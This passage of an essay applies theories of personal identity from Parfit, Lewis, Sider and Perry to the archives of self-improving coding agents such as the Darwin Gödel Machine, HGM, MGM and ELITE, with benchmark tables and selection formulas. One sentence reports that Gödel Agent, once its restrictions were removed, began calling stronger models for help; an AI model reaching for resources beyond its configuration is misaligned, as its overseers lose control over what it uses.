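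In an archive, a threshold fails even without a long chain, because a child that keeps 96% of B's lines would count as B while B is still there with different code. Any rule that allows a child to be identical to a parent that remains in the archive has the same problem.

Xie distinguishes a changed individual from a new one by the kind of change rather than its size. A Dalek individual can gain and lose components, but it cannot change its own runtime, the program that delivers messages and runs those components. It can only write a new runtime into its offspring. Applied to the DGM, a similar rule might count a new tool as a change to the same agent and a new main loop as the start of another. This avoids having to choose an arbitrary percentage, but the rule works in Dalek because the components change in place. In an archive, B would still exist, and it would not have the new tool.

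The better reply is that an edit of any size makes a second agent if it is made to a copy. Nakajima's system has a similar rule. A change made within a run adds an event to the same log, and a second log begins only when someone forks the run by copying its events up to a chosen point. A child with one corrected spelling is then a separate agent in the same ordinary way that identical twins are two people. How much it resembles its parent is a different question, and the answer is a matter of degree.

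This reply needs qualifying, because if copying alone were enough, backing up the example archive to a second disk would create seven more agents. A defender of the node view should instead count entries in the archive, each of which results from one edit (or, for the root, from a human author). The backup holds further copies of the same entries, as two printed books can be copies of the same edition. If two of B's edits happened to produce identical text, they would therefore have made two agents. That is odd, but it is easier to accept than the view that B and C are one agent.

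### The same code with another model

Changing the frozen model can greatly alter a node's behaviour even when its code stays the same. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved when Zhang and colleagues ran the root's code and the best node's code with different models. Each benchmark has its own best node.

| Benchmark | Model during the test | Root's code | Best node's code |
|---|---|---|---|
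| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), as in the search | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| Polyglot | o3-mini, as in the search | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 32.0 | 33.3 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6 | 36.8 |

On SWE-bench, the best node's code scored 26.5 points higher with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with o3-mini, while all the edits that led to that code had added 30 points with the original model. On Polyglot, giving the root Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) raised its score slightly more than all the edits had with o3-mini. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements carry over between models. Their SWE-bench results support this much better than their Polyglot results, where the edits added little more than one point with either Claude model.

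It would be hard to maintain that correcting a spelling makes a new agent but changing the model does not. The argument from coexistence applies here too, because two computers could run the same code at the same time, one with o3-mini and one with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and they would have different success rates.

In the DGM's root agent, the model decides what to do at each step, and the code supplies the tools and instructions. If either is equipment, it is the code. This counts against a possible reply that the model is equipment, and that one node can do well with one model and badly with another, as a cyclist can be fast on one bicycle and slow on another.

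The effect of a piece of code can also depend on the model. On 50 SWE-bench tasks, Xia and colleagues compared their tool-making agent with the plain agent they had built it on. Tool-making raised the score from 62% to 76% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and lowered it from 44% to 14% with GPT-5-Nano, a weaker model that often got stuck in a loop. So we can't describe how such an agent behaves from its code alone.

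The node view should therefore accept that a change of model makes a new agent. If an agent is a model together with a scaffold, as Ren and colleagues hold, the best SWE-bench repository was part of three agents, one for each model in the table. Only the agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) was a node in the archive. A strange consequence is that if Anthropic withdrew that model, every agent in the archive would be lost at once, although all their code survived. A defender can reasonably accept this, since nobody could then run the nodes as they were.

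An agent's configuration may include more than one model. When Yin and colleagues removed the restrictions on Gödel Agent, it began asking stronger models such as GPT-4o for help, so a change to its code also brought in another model. The DGM's Polyglot run is a harder case because it used separate models for editing and testing. Each node in that run is better treated as one agent whose configuration includes two models with different jobs. If an agent could have only one model, each parent would be two agents, one that only made children and one that only took the tests. Treating the node as one agent does mean that its identity depends partly on the researchers' choice of which model to use for which job.

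## The view that each line of descent is an agent

On the node view, no agent in an archive ever gets better. To say, as people ordinarily do, that an agent improved during the run, we need an agent that lasts through edits. A line of descent is a natural candidate, since it has only one node from each generation. But the lines in an archive overlap, because they all begin with the root. David Lewis's *Survival and Identity* (1976) allows for this kind of overlap in its answer to the fission problem.

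### Persons who share their early stages

Lewis thought people extend through time much as roads extend through space. A stage is a short-lived part of a person, such as Adam on the morning before his operation. Lewis called the relation between any two stages of a single person the I-relation. He claimed that it coincides with Relation R, so two stages belong to one person exactly when they are psychologically continuous and connected. A person is then a maximal collection of mutually R-related stages, meaning that no further stage is R-related to all of them. In *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, Lewis (1983) compares persons to trains. A train consists of all the cars coupled together, directly or through other cars, so the three cars in the middle are not a second train.

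Adam's stages before the operation are R-related to Cain's later stages and to Abel's, but Cain's later stages are not R-related to Abel's. There are therefore two maximal collections of R-related stages, one running from Adam to Cain and the other from Adam to Abel. On Lewis's account, these are two persons who existed all along and shared a body until the operation. As Moyer points out, the I-relation is not transitive, so it can link Adam's stages to both men's without making Cain and Abel one person.

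The account depends on Parfit's condition that continuity runs in one direction of time. Gustafsson (2018) also adopts this condition in *Non-branching personal persistence*. Without it, all the stages would belong to one branching person, as they can on John Perry's rival theory.

Some philosophers doubt that stages exist. Lewis replies that a stage is a physical object that walks, talks and thinks, but only briefly. A world made of such objects could match ours in every local quality and causal relation, and he thinks it would then be our world. The doubt has less force for archives, because the outer loop stores each node separately. A critic can hardly deny that R, B and C exist, but can still deny that together they make up an agent.

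### Four lines or seven

The example archive has four lines if each must end at a childless node: R–A–F, R–B–C, R–B–D and R–B–E. This count treats a whole node as one stage. R–B is not a fifth agent because it is only part of a longer line.

However, nodes stay in the archive after they have children. If a stage is a thing as it is at one time, then B before it produced C and B afterwards are two stages, and no two stages could be more continuous. The later B is not on the line to C, which came from the earlier B. So B's own history as a stored node is also a maximal chain, as are A's and R's. There are therefore seven agents, one for each node.

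| Where the line ends | Scores along the line (%) | Included in the count of four |
|---|---|---|
| R | 30 | No |
| A | 30, 20 | No |
| B | 30, 40 | No |
| C | 30, 40, 45 | Yes |
| D | 30, 40, 40 | Yes |
| E | 30, 40, 29 | Yes |
| F | 30, 20, 20 | Yes |

The larger count, seven, is better. If the agent that ends at C included the whole of B, it would solve 40% of the tasks and 45% of them at the same time, which is the problem that led to the node view. On the count of seven, the agent that ends at C is no longer at B once C exists. The later stages of B belong to the line that ends at B and to the lines of any children B has yet to produce. This count also suits the DGM, in which, as Zhang and colleagues emphasise, an old node can lead to an improvement long after the loop first stored it.

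There are also seven agents on the node view, but their histories are different. The agent at C began with a score of 45% on the node view, whereas on the line view it began at the root with 30%. On the line view, the archive from the SWE-bench run would hold about 42 agents, all of which shared a first stage at the root.

### How many agents are at the root

On this view, seven agents share the root, even though before its first edit it is one repository that runs with one model. If the run had stopped after the first child, there would have been only two agents. If someone resumed the archive next year and D produced a child, the root would turn out to have been a stage of eight agents, although the root would not have changed. On the count of four, a child of D would lengthen an existing line, while another child of B would add a fifth agent.

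Parfit made this complaint about the human case in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, his reply in the volume that contained Lewis's paper. He objects that the person before the operation is like any ordinary single person, and that Lewis counts two people only because of what happens later. He compares this to claiming that East and West Germany were already different nations before 1945.

Lewis counts persons by whether they are identical at a time, which means that they share their stage at that time. People often count this way instead of by identity. Moyer quotes Lewis's example of a duplication centre, where the natural answer to how many persons entered yesterday is one, even if two came out. In the same way, there is one agent at the root before the first edit. If the root produces A first, there are then two agents, since the lines that end at A and F share one stage and the other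 five lines share another. By the end there are seven. The rule always gives the number of nodes in the archive at the time, so applying it doesn't require knowing the future.

Philosophers dispute whether counting by identity at a time is really counting. In *All the World's a Stage*, Sider (1996) imagines that he is alone in a room and a caller tells him there are two people in it. The caller then explains that there is only one if he counts by identity at the present time. Sider says he would suspect double talk. Lewis had cited a case where two roads merge for a stretch, and a walker who asks how many roads she must cross there is told "one". Sider thinks she is asking about segments of road. If a single winding road crossed her path three times, the helpful answer would be "three".

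Moyer defends Lewis's rule with the example of a statue made today from a lump of clay. People count one object on the mantelpiece even when they know that the lump existed before the statue. Both sides agree that the everyday answer is one, but they disagree about whether there is also a stricter sense in which the answer is two. This disagreement matters little for the root, since its seven agents take a test together, in one run with one score and one bill.

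Some dependence on later events is harmless. In an example from Roache's *Fission, cohabitation, and the concern for future survival* (2010), a politician is already the future prime minister before the election, though only because of how the election turns out. But Roache argues that the politician would have existed whatever the result, whereas two people who share a stage exist as two only because of the later split. There is therefore a sense in which neither of them can die before it. Roache concludes that their concern for survival is unlike ours and cannot show what matters to ordinary people.

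The same oddity arises in an archive. Deleting the root before its first edit could not destroy seven agents, because without the later edits there would have been only one. This would be a serious defect if the number of agents at the root determined something important, such as how much credit to give or how much harm a deletion does. It matters little in a history of the run, because its writer already knows where the tree branched.

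In a 1986 passage that Sider quotes, Lewis admits that all the ways of counting are unattractive, but adds that people divide only in "science fiction stories and philosophy examples". That excuse is not available for the DGM, where every successful edit is a division. Sider thinks it was never a good excuse, because the rarity of division does not affect whether a way of counting works.

The obvious alternative is a rule against branching, but it has problems besides delayed copies. Gustafsson tests an early version from Parfit, which says that an earlier and a later person are the same if they are continuous and neither has a contemporary who is continuous with the other. Suppose one of the two people produced by a division dies young. Under this rule, the original is the same person as the survivor in old age, but not the same person as the survivor just after the division.

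A failed edit has the same structure if copying preserves continuity. Suppose the root's first child fails its tests and the loop discards it. Under this rule, the root is the same agent before and after the test, but not during it. Gustafsson proposes a more complicated rule to avoid such results. Lewis does not need one, because he accepts that persons can share stages.

### What a shared stage can want

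Lewis hoped to show that Parfit and common sense were both right about survival. He argued that if the I-relation and Relation R always hold between the same stages, then both Relation R and identity can be what matters in survival.

Parfit did not accept this. Suppose Abel dies soon after the operation and Cain lives for many years. The stage they shared is R-related to Cain's old age. If R is what matters, Abel had what matters in survival, but only because someone else lived on. Parfit asks, "But isn't this the wrong person?" Lewis had shown that any two R-related stages are both stages of some person. He needed to show that every stage R-related to one of Abel's stages is a stage of Abel's, which is false in a case of division.

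The objection also applies to the archive. The root is continuous with C, which reached 45%, but C is not part of the line that ends at E. That line finished at 29%, one point below where it started.

In his postscript, Lewis grants that Abel does not survive for long but denies that Abel could have wanted specifically his own survival. The stage Abel and Cain share "does the thinking for both", so it cannot want one thing for Abel and another for Cain. It can have at most a plural wish, either weak (let at least one of us survive) or strong (let all of us survive). Cain's survival satisfies the weak wish for both, and Lewis thinks the wish is mainly weak. If Abel had the strong wish, Cain would have it too, and Abel's death would frustrate it for both, yet Cain clearly gets what matters.

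Lewis supports this with a kind of insurance from Justin Leiber's novel *Beyond Rejection*. A company periodically records your mind and, after a fatal accident, plays the latest recording into the blank brain of a new body. One person dies in the accident and another, who shared all the stages up to the recording, lives on. Anyone who would be fairly content with this policy, or who objects only to the new body, has mainly the weak wish. Lewis adds that people who do not expect to divide must also have the weak wish. Their thought "let me survive" assumes that there is just one of them, so nothing could satisfy it if they were about to divide.

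There are two main ways to resist the postscript. Sider denies that what matters to someone depends on what they can want. If a man in a coma will wake in a year and be tortured, the torture is bad for him now, although he can't want anything. Likewise, a person's future should not include the torture of someone he once shared a stage with.

The other reply is that the two people have two thoughts from the start. According to Roache, Eugene Mills proposed that they have separate but exactly similar streams of consciousness, so each can use "me" to refer to himself. *The Problem of Too Many Mental Tokens Reconsidered* supports a similar conclusion with the case of Tom, who thinks "grass is green" throughout an operation that divides him into two people, both of whom are still thinking it afterwards. The paper argues that, unlike a stream of consciousness, a thought has no earlier and later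 parts, so the two people cannot have shared the first part of one thought. The best remaining option is that there were two thoughts even before the split.

A node may want nothing, but B's prompt could still contain an instruction to keep its line going. Lewis's premise is easier to defend here than in the human case, because the instruction is one piece of text in one file. It cannot refer to C's line in one copy and to E's in another until copies exist.

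### A parent whose lines mostly stop

Suppose B's instruction is "let us continue", where a line continues if the loop keeps editing its newest node. Suppose also that the loop extends only C for the rest of the run. On the weak reading, the instruction succeeds because one line continues. On the strong reading, it fails for the lines that end at B, D and E, though all three nodes are still stored and the loop could return to them.

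The strong reading would fail in almost any archive. In the SWE-bench run, nearly half of the new agents could not edit code, so their lines ended soon after splitting off, as Abel's life does. The weak reading fits this process well because the stored parent works like the recording in the insurance scheme. When a child fails, the loop can start again from the parent's code. A developer who wants one good agent at the end has no reason to ask for more.

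"Let us continue" succeeds if one line continues, but that success is a fact about B's descendants as a group. The line that ends at E still ended, and the wish would have succeeded equally if the loop had extended E and abandoned C. Lewis may be right about what a shared stage can want, and Parfit may also be right that the survivor is someone else. A report of the success should therefore name the line that continued.

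### The agent as its present stage

Sider accepts Lewis's stages but thinks that a person is a single stage, the present one, rather than a collection of them. On Sider's view, other stages make statements about the person's past and future true. "Ted was once a boy" means that Ted is I-related to some earlier stage that is a boy. The earlier and later stages I-related to Ted are his temporal counterparts. The idea comes from Lewis's account of possibility, on which "he might have won" is true of a man who lost an election because someone very like him wins in another possible world.

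Critics object that a counterpart's boyhood happened to somebody else. Sider answers that Ted himself has the property of having once been a boy, and that the earlier stage only explains how he comes to have it. Sider admits that on this view nothing strictly exists at more than one time, but he regards that as a minor drawback.

If Ted divides into Fred and Ed, Sider can say that Ted will be Fred and that Ted will be Ed. It does not follow that Ted will be both Fred and Ed, because that would require a single later stage to be both men. By ordinary counting, there is one person before the division.

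On Sider's view, the archive has one agent at its root, whatever the outer loop does later. That agent will be A and will be B, and it will also still be R, because the parent remains. It will score 45% and it will score 20%, though no single stage will do both. C can truly count the 30% as its own past score, which the node view does not allow. In practice, the view is close to the node view, but with a better account of "was" and "will".

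Predictions about the root, however, are easy to satisfy. "This agent will reach 45%" is true of the root as soon as any one branch reaches 45%, even if every other branch gets worse. On Lewis's view the same sentence is ambiguous, because it is true of the line that ends at C and false of the other six. The ambiguity is useful because the speaker has to say which line they mean.

Sider's view also has trouble with counting over a period of time. If time is continuous, there are infinitely many momentary stages between any two times, so "How many people sat in this office during the last hour?" has no sensible answer in terms of stages. Sider concedes that in such cases "person" refers to whole histories. "How many agents did this run produce?" is the same kind of question, so he would need something like Lewis's lines, or a count of stored nodes, to answer it.

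### A definite history

On the line view, "the agent's history" has an exact meaning once we name the node where the line ends. Every node has one parent, so the history of the agent at C is R, then B, then C, without anything that happened at A, D, E or F. In the SWE-bench run, the winning agent's history includes the two dips on the way to the best node but not the failures on other branches.

The history is definite only in hindsight, because many lines lead forward from the root but only one leads back from C. The history also depends on how much change one agent can undergo. According to *Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?* (2001), Lewis required direct psychological connections, not just a chain of them. He accepted that a body that outlived those connections would belong to different persons at different times. His example was Methuselah, who lives for 969 years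 in the Bible.

A long line of descent could, like Methuselah, contain many overlapping agents even if it never branched. Suppose again that each edit replaces 4% of the code at random, and that two nodes on a line belong to one agent only if the later one keeps at least half of the earlier one's code. Sixteen edits leave 52% of the earlier code, and seventeen leave just under half. If each node counts as one stage, an unbranched line of 50 edits would contain 35 overlapping agents, each 17 nodes long.

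The remedy is to require only a chain of close connections, an option that Gustafsson says Lewis left open. A line is then one agent however long it becomes, even if its last node has almost none of the root's code.

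## The view that the whole tree is one agent

On the line view, seven agents overlap at the root of the example archive. The count is simpler if one agent can have several futures, because the whole archive can then be a single agent that branches.

In *Can the Self Divide?*, Perry (1972) worked out a view of this kind for people. In his story, surgeons remove the brains of three patients, Brown, Jones and Smith, so that a machine can build a healthier copy of each brain. A nurse overturns the cart and ruins the brains of Brown and Smith. To hide the accident, he puts Jones's brain through the machine three times and sends the copies back to the operating room. As Jones's old heart fails, two people wake up in the bodies of Smith and Brown, and each claims to be Jones.

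### Lifetimes that branch

According to Morel's *The division of individuals*, Perry develops three ways of talking about the case, each with its own concept of a person. In the branch language, a person is roughly one unbranching history, as on Lewis's view. In the person-stage language, names refer to stages. Perry prefers the lifetime language, in which a person is the lifetime of some stage, meaning that stage and every earlier or later stage continuous with it.

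Before the operation, Jones's lifetime is shaped like a Y. Afterwards, each of the two people who wake up has a lifetime made of the stem and one arm. *Other versions of multiple occupancy* (1999), a set of course notes from Pomona College, explains that the number of people in Jones's room before the operation therefore depends on when the question is asked. The answer is one if someone asks before the operation and two if someone asks afterwards, because two lifetimes then include the stem.

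Parfit complained that, on Lewis's view, the "one person" about to divide is "really two non-identical persons". Perry avoids this complaint because, on his view, each stage has exactly one lifetime, so there is only one person before the division. The drawback is that the right answer to a question about the past changes once the division has happened.

In the example, this applies to each node as it was when it entered the archive. Everything later is continuous with R, so R's lifetime is the whole tree. B's lifetime is R, B, C, D and E. C's lifetime is only R, B and C, because continuity runs in one direction of time and so does not link C to D or E. Unlike a clade, a lifetime reaches back to the root, so R belongs to B's lifetime but not to B's clade.

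Parents remain in the archive, which complicates matters. C comes from B as it was before the edit, so the stored B that remains afterwards has a lifetime of R, B, D and E. After all three edits, B's lifetime is just R and B. The root's lifetime likewise stops being the whole tree after its first edit, and by the end of the run no stage has the whole tree as its lifetime. In Perry's language, someone writing up the finished run therefore can't refer to the tree by pointing to any node in it. They would have to say something like "the agent we started with", meaning the root before its first edit. That meaning is natural, and a defender of the tree view should probably adopt it.

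Eric Olson had claimed that Perry's solution depends on a four-dimensional metaphysics. Perry returns to the case in *Time, Fission, and Personal Identity* and denies this. The dispute, like the doubts about stages, matters less for archives.

### Continuity between siblings

C and D still have different lifetimes on Perry's view. Johanna Seibt's *Fission, sameness, and survival* offers a way to connect them more closely. Seibt argues that Parfit's own definitions make Relation R hold across branches as well as along them, which she calls "interbranch survival". Cain and Abel wake up with the same beliefs, desires and character, and both have them because of Adam. This gives them many psychological connections, and Parfit allows these to have any cause when the question is what matters in survival. To deny that Relation R holds between the two men, he needs the separate condition that continuity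 runs in one direction of time.

Without that condition, even Lewis's definition of a person makes the whole archive one agent. Shared code gives this view some support. Suppose again that each edit replaces 4% of the lines at random. C and F, which are four edits apart by way of the root, then share about 85% of their lines, far more than the root shares with a node 50 edits below it. A threshold low enough to count a long line of descent as one agent would also count many nodes on different branches as the same agent.

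Seibt thinks interbranch survival leaves Parfit with three bad options, but she does not conclude that a person is the whole tree. Parfit's notion of personal identity may be circular, Relation R may fail to capture what people ordinarily mean by survival, or talk of a person branching may be empty.

The view's most serious problem, when applied to an archive, is that it fails to capture survival. Suppose the outer loop deleted C and kept D. D has most of C's code but lacks the edit that raised the score from 40% to 45%. If D's existence were enough for C to survive, no agent would be lost when C was deleted, and the same would hold for any node with a sibling. A relation that weak can connect the whole tree, but it doesn't capture what people usually mean when they say an agent survived.

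Seibt thinks we can still use Parfit's argument to distinguish sameness from numerical identity. A defender of the tree view could accept this and say that C and D are the same agent without being one and the same node.

### Aspens and species

Biologists already treat some branching things as individuals. A quaking aspen can grow from one seed into a whole grove by sending up new stems from its roots. Botanists call the genetic individual a genet and each stem a ramet. Pando, an aspen grove in Utah, has tens of thousands of stems but is a single genet. It can correctly be counted as one plant or as thousands of trees, depending on whether one counts genets or ramets.

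An archive resembles a genet in that both start from one origin and grow by repeated copying. But the aspen stems in a genet have almost the same genes and can share water through their roots, whereas each edit in an archive is meant to make a child different from its parent, and in the DGM nothing passes between two nodes after copying. The comparison gives a reason to call the tree one individual by descent, but no reason to think it acts as one.

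Species are a looser parallel. The biologist Michael Ghiselin and the philosopher David Hull argued that a species is an individual, not a class. On their view, tigers are parts of their species, and an animal exactly like a tiger that evolved on another planet would not be a tiger. This fits an archive well, since an independently written program identical to C would not belong to the tree. But a species does not hunt as its tigers do, so a thing can have a beginning, an end and parts without being an agent.

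### Ranking a node by its clade

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, or HGM, uses clades in practice. Wang and colleagues released it in October 2025 and presented it at ICLR in 2026. They took the idea of a clade from the biologist Julian Huxley and named the machine partly after him.

The DGM favours nodes that score well themselves. Wang and colleagues wanted to favour nodes whose descendants would score well, so they defined a node's clade metaproductivity, or CMP:

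`CMP(a) = E[ max U(x), for all x in the clade of a when the run ends ]`

U(x) is the true success rate of node x, and E is the average over the ways the rest of the run might go. CMP is the expected success rate of the best node in the clade, assuming the system can identify it. Wang and colleagues also defined global metaproductivity, which uses the best node in the whole tree. They considered it too broad to be practical and built their method on the clade.

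The true CMP is unknown during a run, so the outer loop estimates it by pooling all the tests in a clade and calculating the share that succeeded. The table gives these estimates for the example, assuming that every node has attempted 100 tasks.

| Node | Own score (%) | Nodes in its clade | Success rate of the clade (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 30 | All seven | 32 |
| A | 20 | A, F | 20 |
| B | 40 | B, C, D, E | 38.5 |
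| C | 45 | C | 45 |
| D | 40 | D | 40 |
| E | 29 | E | 29 |
| F | 20 | F | 20 |

B's estimate is below its own score because E lowers the average, although CMP depends only on the best node. HGM partly corrects for this by testing promising nodes more often. If C had attempted 400 tasks and still solved 45% of them, the estimate for B would rise to about 41%.

To choose the next parent, the loop draws a random number for every node and picks the node with the highest:

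`draw(a) ~ Beta( t × (1 + successes), t × (1 + failures) )`

The successes and failures are those of the whole clade. A Beta distribution produces numbers between 0 and 1, centred near the clade's success rate, and its spread narrows as evidence accumulates. In the table, B's clade has four times as many tests as C's, so draws for C vary about twice as much. The factor t is the total budget divided by the remaining budget. It starts at 1 and grows, so the loop explores early and concentrates on the leading clades towards the end.

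HGM also separates testing from editing. The DGM runs a batch of tests on each new node, whereas HGM tests one node on one task at a time, choosing the node by a similar draw from that node's own record. HGM adds a node only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of nodes. After 800 tests, that allows about 55 nodes.

Wang and colleagues then checked how well a node's score predicts the success of its descendants. For each node, they correlated the figure that each method uses to choose parents with the highest score among the node's descendants, excluding the node itself. A correlation of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no linear relation. One of the methods they tested was SICA, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, which always edits the best node so far.

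| Method | What it uses as a predictor | 60 SWE-bench tasks | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGM | Node's own score | 0.285 | 0.383 |
| SICA | Node's own score | 0.444 | 0.274 |
| HGM | Success rate of the clade | 0.778 | 0.626 |

HGM's estimate excludes the node's own tests and the branch with the best descendant, since the answer would otherwise have been part of the prediction. The figures in the table give more weight to predictions based on more tests. Without this weighting, HGM's advantage over the DGM shrinks on SWE-bench (0.512 against 0.406) but grows on Polyglot. Each method was also measured on the tree it had grown, so the comparison is not quite like for like. Still, a node's own score predicted its descendants' performance only weakly in both systems that relied on it.

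All three methods started from an agent that solved 40% of the 60 SWE-bench tasks. After 800 tests, HGM's best agent solved 56.7% and the DGM's 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. SICA's best agent solved 50.0%, but after 360 tests SICA ran into repeated errors because its queries had become too long for the language model. HGM more clearly saved computation, using 517 CPU-hours compared with the DGM's 1,231. In a longer run on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, HGM raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%.

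None of this makes a clade an agent. Dairy farmers value a bull by how much milk his daughters give, but that doesn't make the bull and his daughters one animal. CMP also depends only on the best node, so a clade with one excellent node and fifty useless ones scores as high as a clade with fifty-one excellent nodes. This would be a strange way to value an agent if all the nodes were parts of it.

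A theorem in the same paper offers a better argument for the clade. Wang and colleagues prove that a system that knew the true CMP could make the same choices as Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine. They assume that only the final agent's performance counts, that tests are repeatable, that proofs use no resources and that every edit uses the same amount. The Gödel Machine is a single machine that rewrites itself, so its descendants are its own later states. One could therefore say that valuing a node by its clade treats the clade as the node's own future.

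In the proof, the machine keeps either the parent or the child at each step and can't go back to the version it gave up, so its history never branches. The theorem supports the idea that one agent can last through many edits, but it doesn't address whether one agent can be in several branches at once.

### One score, one plan

The example tree scores 20% at A and 45% at C at the same time, which is not a contradiction if A and C are different parts of one agent. But the tree as a whole then has no obvious score. The average over its seven nodes is 32%, and the best is 45%. If a task counts as solved when any node solves it, the tree could score anywhere from 45% to 100%, depending on how far the nodes solve different tasks. To achieve that score in practice, someone would have to recognise the correct answer among seven attempts. Neither the DGM nor HGM does this, and the user gets only one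 node at the end.

Unequal parts can make up an agent. A football team has a goalkeeper who rarely scores and a striker who often does, yet we can sensibly say that the team won. The players follow a common plan and respond to one another, but C and D do neither. They run separately and exchange no messages, and an edit to one does not affect the other.

Any records the nodes carry tend to follow lines of descent. Wang and colleagues found that many of HGM's agents saved their changes in a file inside their own repository. When a descendant changed that file too, the new record contained a record of the older one, and these layers built up over several edits. In the example, C and D could both inherit such a file from B, but neither's copy would contain the other's changes.

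The outer loop is a more promising source of unity. It holds the records of every node, compares them and divides one budget among them. In Wang and colleagues' formal description, the loop follows a policy that observes the archive and chooses whether to edit or test a node, with the aim of making the final agent as good as possible. Reinforcement learning researchers would normally call something that follows such a policy an agent.

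But that makes the loop the agent and the tree the thing it works on. Zhang and colleagues similarly don't count the exploration process as part of the agent's own code.

Someone could reply that the agent is the loop and the tree together. Suppose researchers stop a DGM run halfway and continue it with HGM's loop. Every node keeps its code, its score and its parent. If the loop is part of the agent, the agent has lost the part that did all its planning, but if descent alone makes the tree one agent, the agent is unchanged. People who call the tree one agent seem to have common descent in mind, and the loop does not provide that. It gives the nodes a common aim, which could later pass to a different set of nodes.

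### Learning from another line

The case for the tree would be stronger if its branches affected one another. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, a system from August 2026, they do. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, kept HGM's method of choosing nodes but changed the evidence that an edit can use. Their system, MGM, has three kinds of edit:

- Clonal mutation uses the record of one failed task, as in HGM.
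- Reaction-norm mutation compares one node's records on two tasks, to find a weakness that shows up in both.
- Cross-lineage hybridization compares the records of two nodes from different lines on the same task.

When all three are possible, the loop picks clonal mutation 10% of the time and each of the others 45% of the time.

Suppose the loop selects C and finds a task that C solved and E failed. It then makes E the parent instead of C. If both nodes had failed, the parent would have been the one with the better overall performance. E receives both records, but no source files from C, and edits a copy of its own code. The resulting node, G, enters the archive as a child of E. Liu and colleagues want E to work out what C did differently and find its own way of doing it.

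They explain the advantage with a simple model in which an agent has 100 features and each task depends on five of them. If one faulty feature causes a failure, an editor who sees only that failure has a one in five chance of picking the right feature to repair. If a successful record from another node rules out two of the five, the chance rises to one in three. The model shows why a comparison would help if it rules out some features, but it assumes that comparisons do this.

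In the experiments, MGM and HGM started from the same agent and had the same budget of 200 tests and 24 edits. The language model was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

| Benchmark | Starting agent (%) | HGM (%) | MGM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified | 68.3 | 73.3 | 78.3 |
| Polyglot subset | 50.8 | 77.9 | 93.2 |

The difference on SWE-bench is three tasks. The result on Polyglot is more impressive. The agent MGM produced there also raised the score on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, from 16.7% to 26.7%, while HGM's agent lowered it to 13.3%.

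It is less certain how much of this comes from exchange between lines. MGM scored only 74.6% on Polyglot without hybridization, which suggests that hybridization matters a great deal. But HGM scored 77.9% with neither of the new kinds of edit. Either reaction-norm mutation is harmful by itself or scores vary by several points between runs, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could do only a few independent runs.

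Zhou and colleagues classify self-improving systems by how a new version depends on earlier ones. In a sequence, each new version builds on the current one. In a tree, old versions can branch, but each child has one parent. In a graph, a new version can draw on several earlier versions or lines. They class the DGM and HGM as trees and MGM as a graph, but Liu and colleagues themselves describe MGM's archive as a tree. Both descriptions are right, because each child in MGM copies its code from one parent but can use information from several earlier versions or lines.

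Which structure matters for identity depends on whether information from a record is enough for continuity. One lesson is surely not enough. A chess player who learns an opening from a rival's games does not become a continuation of her rival. Similarly, G has nearly all of E's code but perhaps only one habit of C's, so it has far fewer connections to C than Parfit's definition of strong connectedness requires.

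Repeated exchanges between lines could change this. After twenty hybridizations, a node might get more of its behaviour from other lines than from its own early ancestors. The archive would then resemble an interbreeding species, in which genes from one family spread through the whole population. The tree would be a more tightly connected individual than a grove of aspens, although its nodes would still attempt every task alone.

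### Merging variants, and Parfit on fusion

Branches come closer to rejoining in ELITE (Explore-then-Integrate), a system from November 2026 described in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026). Each generation, ELITE proposes seven improvements to the current agent and builds each one in a separate copy of it. Scripts check that the seven variants run and have the required interfaces. A language model then reads the variants' code to find changes that would work together, duplicate each other or conflict, and writes the compatible ones into a fresh copy of the current agent. This new version replaces the current agent only if it passes a stricter set of checks.

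ELITE is called "evaluation-free" because it never runs a variant on benchmark tasks during this process. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model, it raised the score on 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks from 60.0% to 85.6% on average over three runs. The DGM reached 86.7% and HGM 88.3%, but each needed about 800 tests. ELITE took 4.9 hours, compared with 43.2 for the DGM and 15.7 for HGM. On SWE-bench Verified, which none of the three had used for improvement, ELITE's agent scored 73.3%, while the other two scored about the same as the starting agent, which scored 64.0%.

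Without the checks on whether code runs, the final agents did worse on average than the starting agent. Merging was not always the best way to raise a particular score. When the researchers instead tested the seven variants on 30 of the Pro tasks and kept the best, the final agent scored 91.7% on Pro but did worse than ELITE's on the other two benchmarks. They ran this method only once.

In one generation, for example, one variant could read a command's complete output, and another reported whether the command had succeeded. The merged agent did both. After the first accepted merge in the same run, the merged agent solved 81.7% of the Pro tasks, which was more than five of the seven variants but less than the best one. Six of the variants scored between 76.7% and 83.3%, and the other scored 3.3%.

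In the example, ELITE would build C, D and E from B and then write a new node, H, that combines C's change with D's. H is a child of B because it is copied from B, but it also descends from C and D because its new features come from them. The logic of fission also applies in reverse. If being continued in H were enough for identity, C and D would both be H, so C would be D, although their code differs.

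In *Personal Identity*, Parfit considers the human version, in which two people fuse into one. Someone who admires Palladio and plans to visit Venice might fuse with someone who admires Giotto and plans to visit Padua, and the resulting person could have both tastes and both plans. Where the two people's traits conflict, Parfit imagines the traits cancelling out. If one loves red hair and always votes Conservative, and the other hates red hair and always votes Labour, the resulting person is indifferent to red hair and is a floating voter.

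Parfit thinks regarding fusion as death is less absurd than regarding division as death, because the resulting person is not wholly like either original. But he points out that people often welcome changes to their character, and concludes that fusion is neither clearly survival nor clearly failure to survive. What matters in survival can therefore come in degrees.

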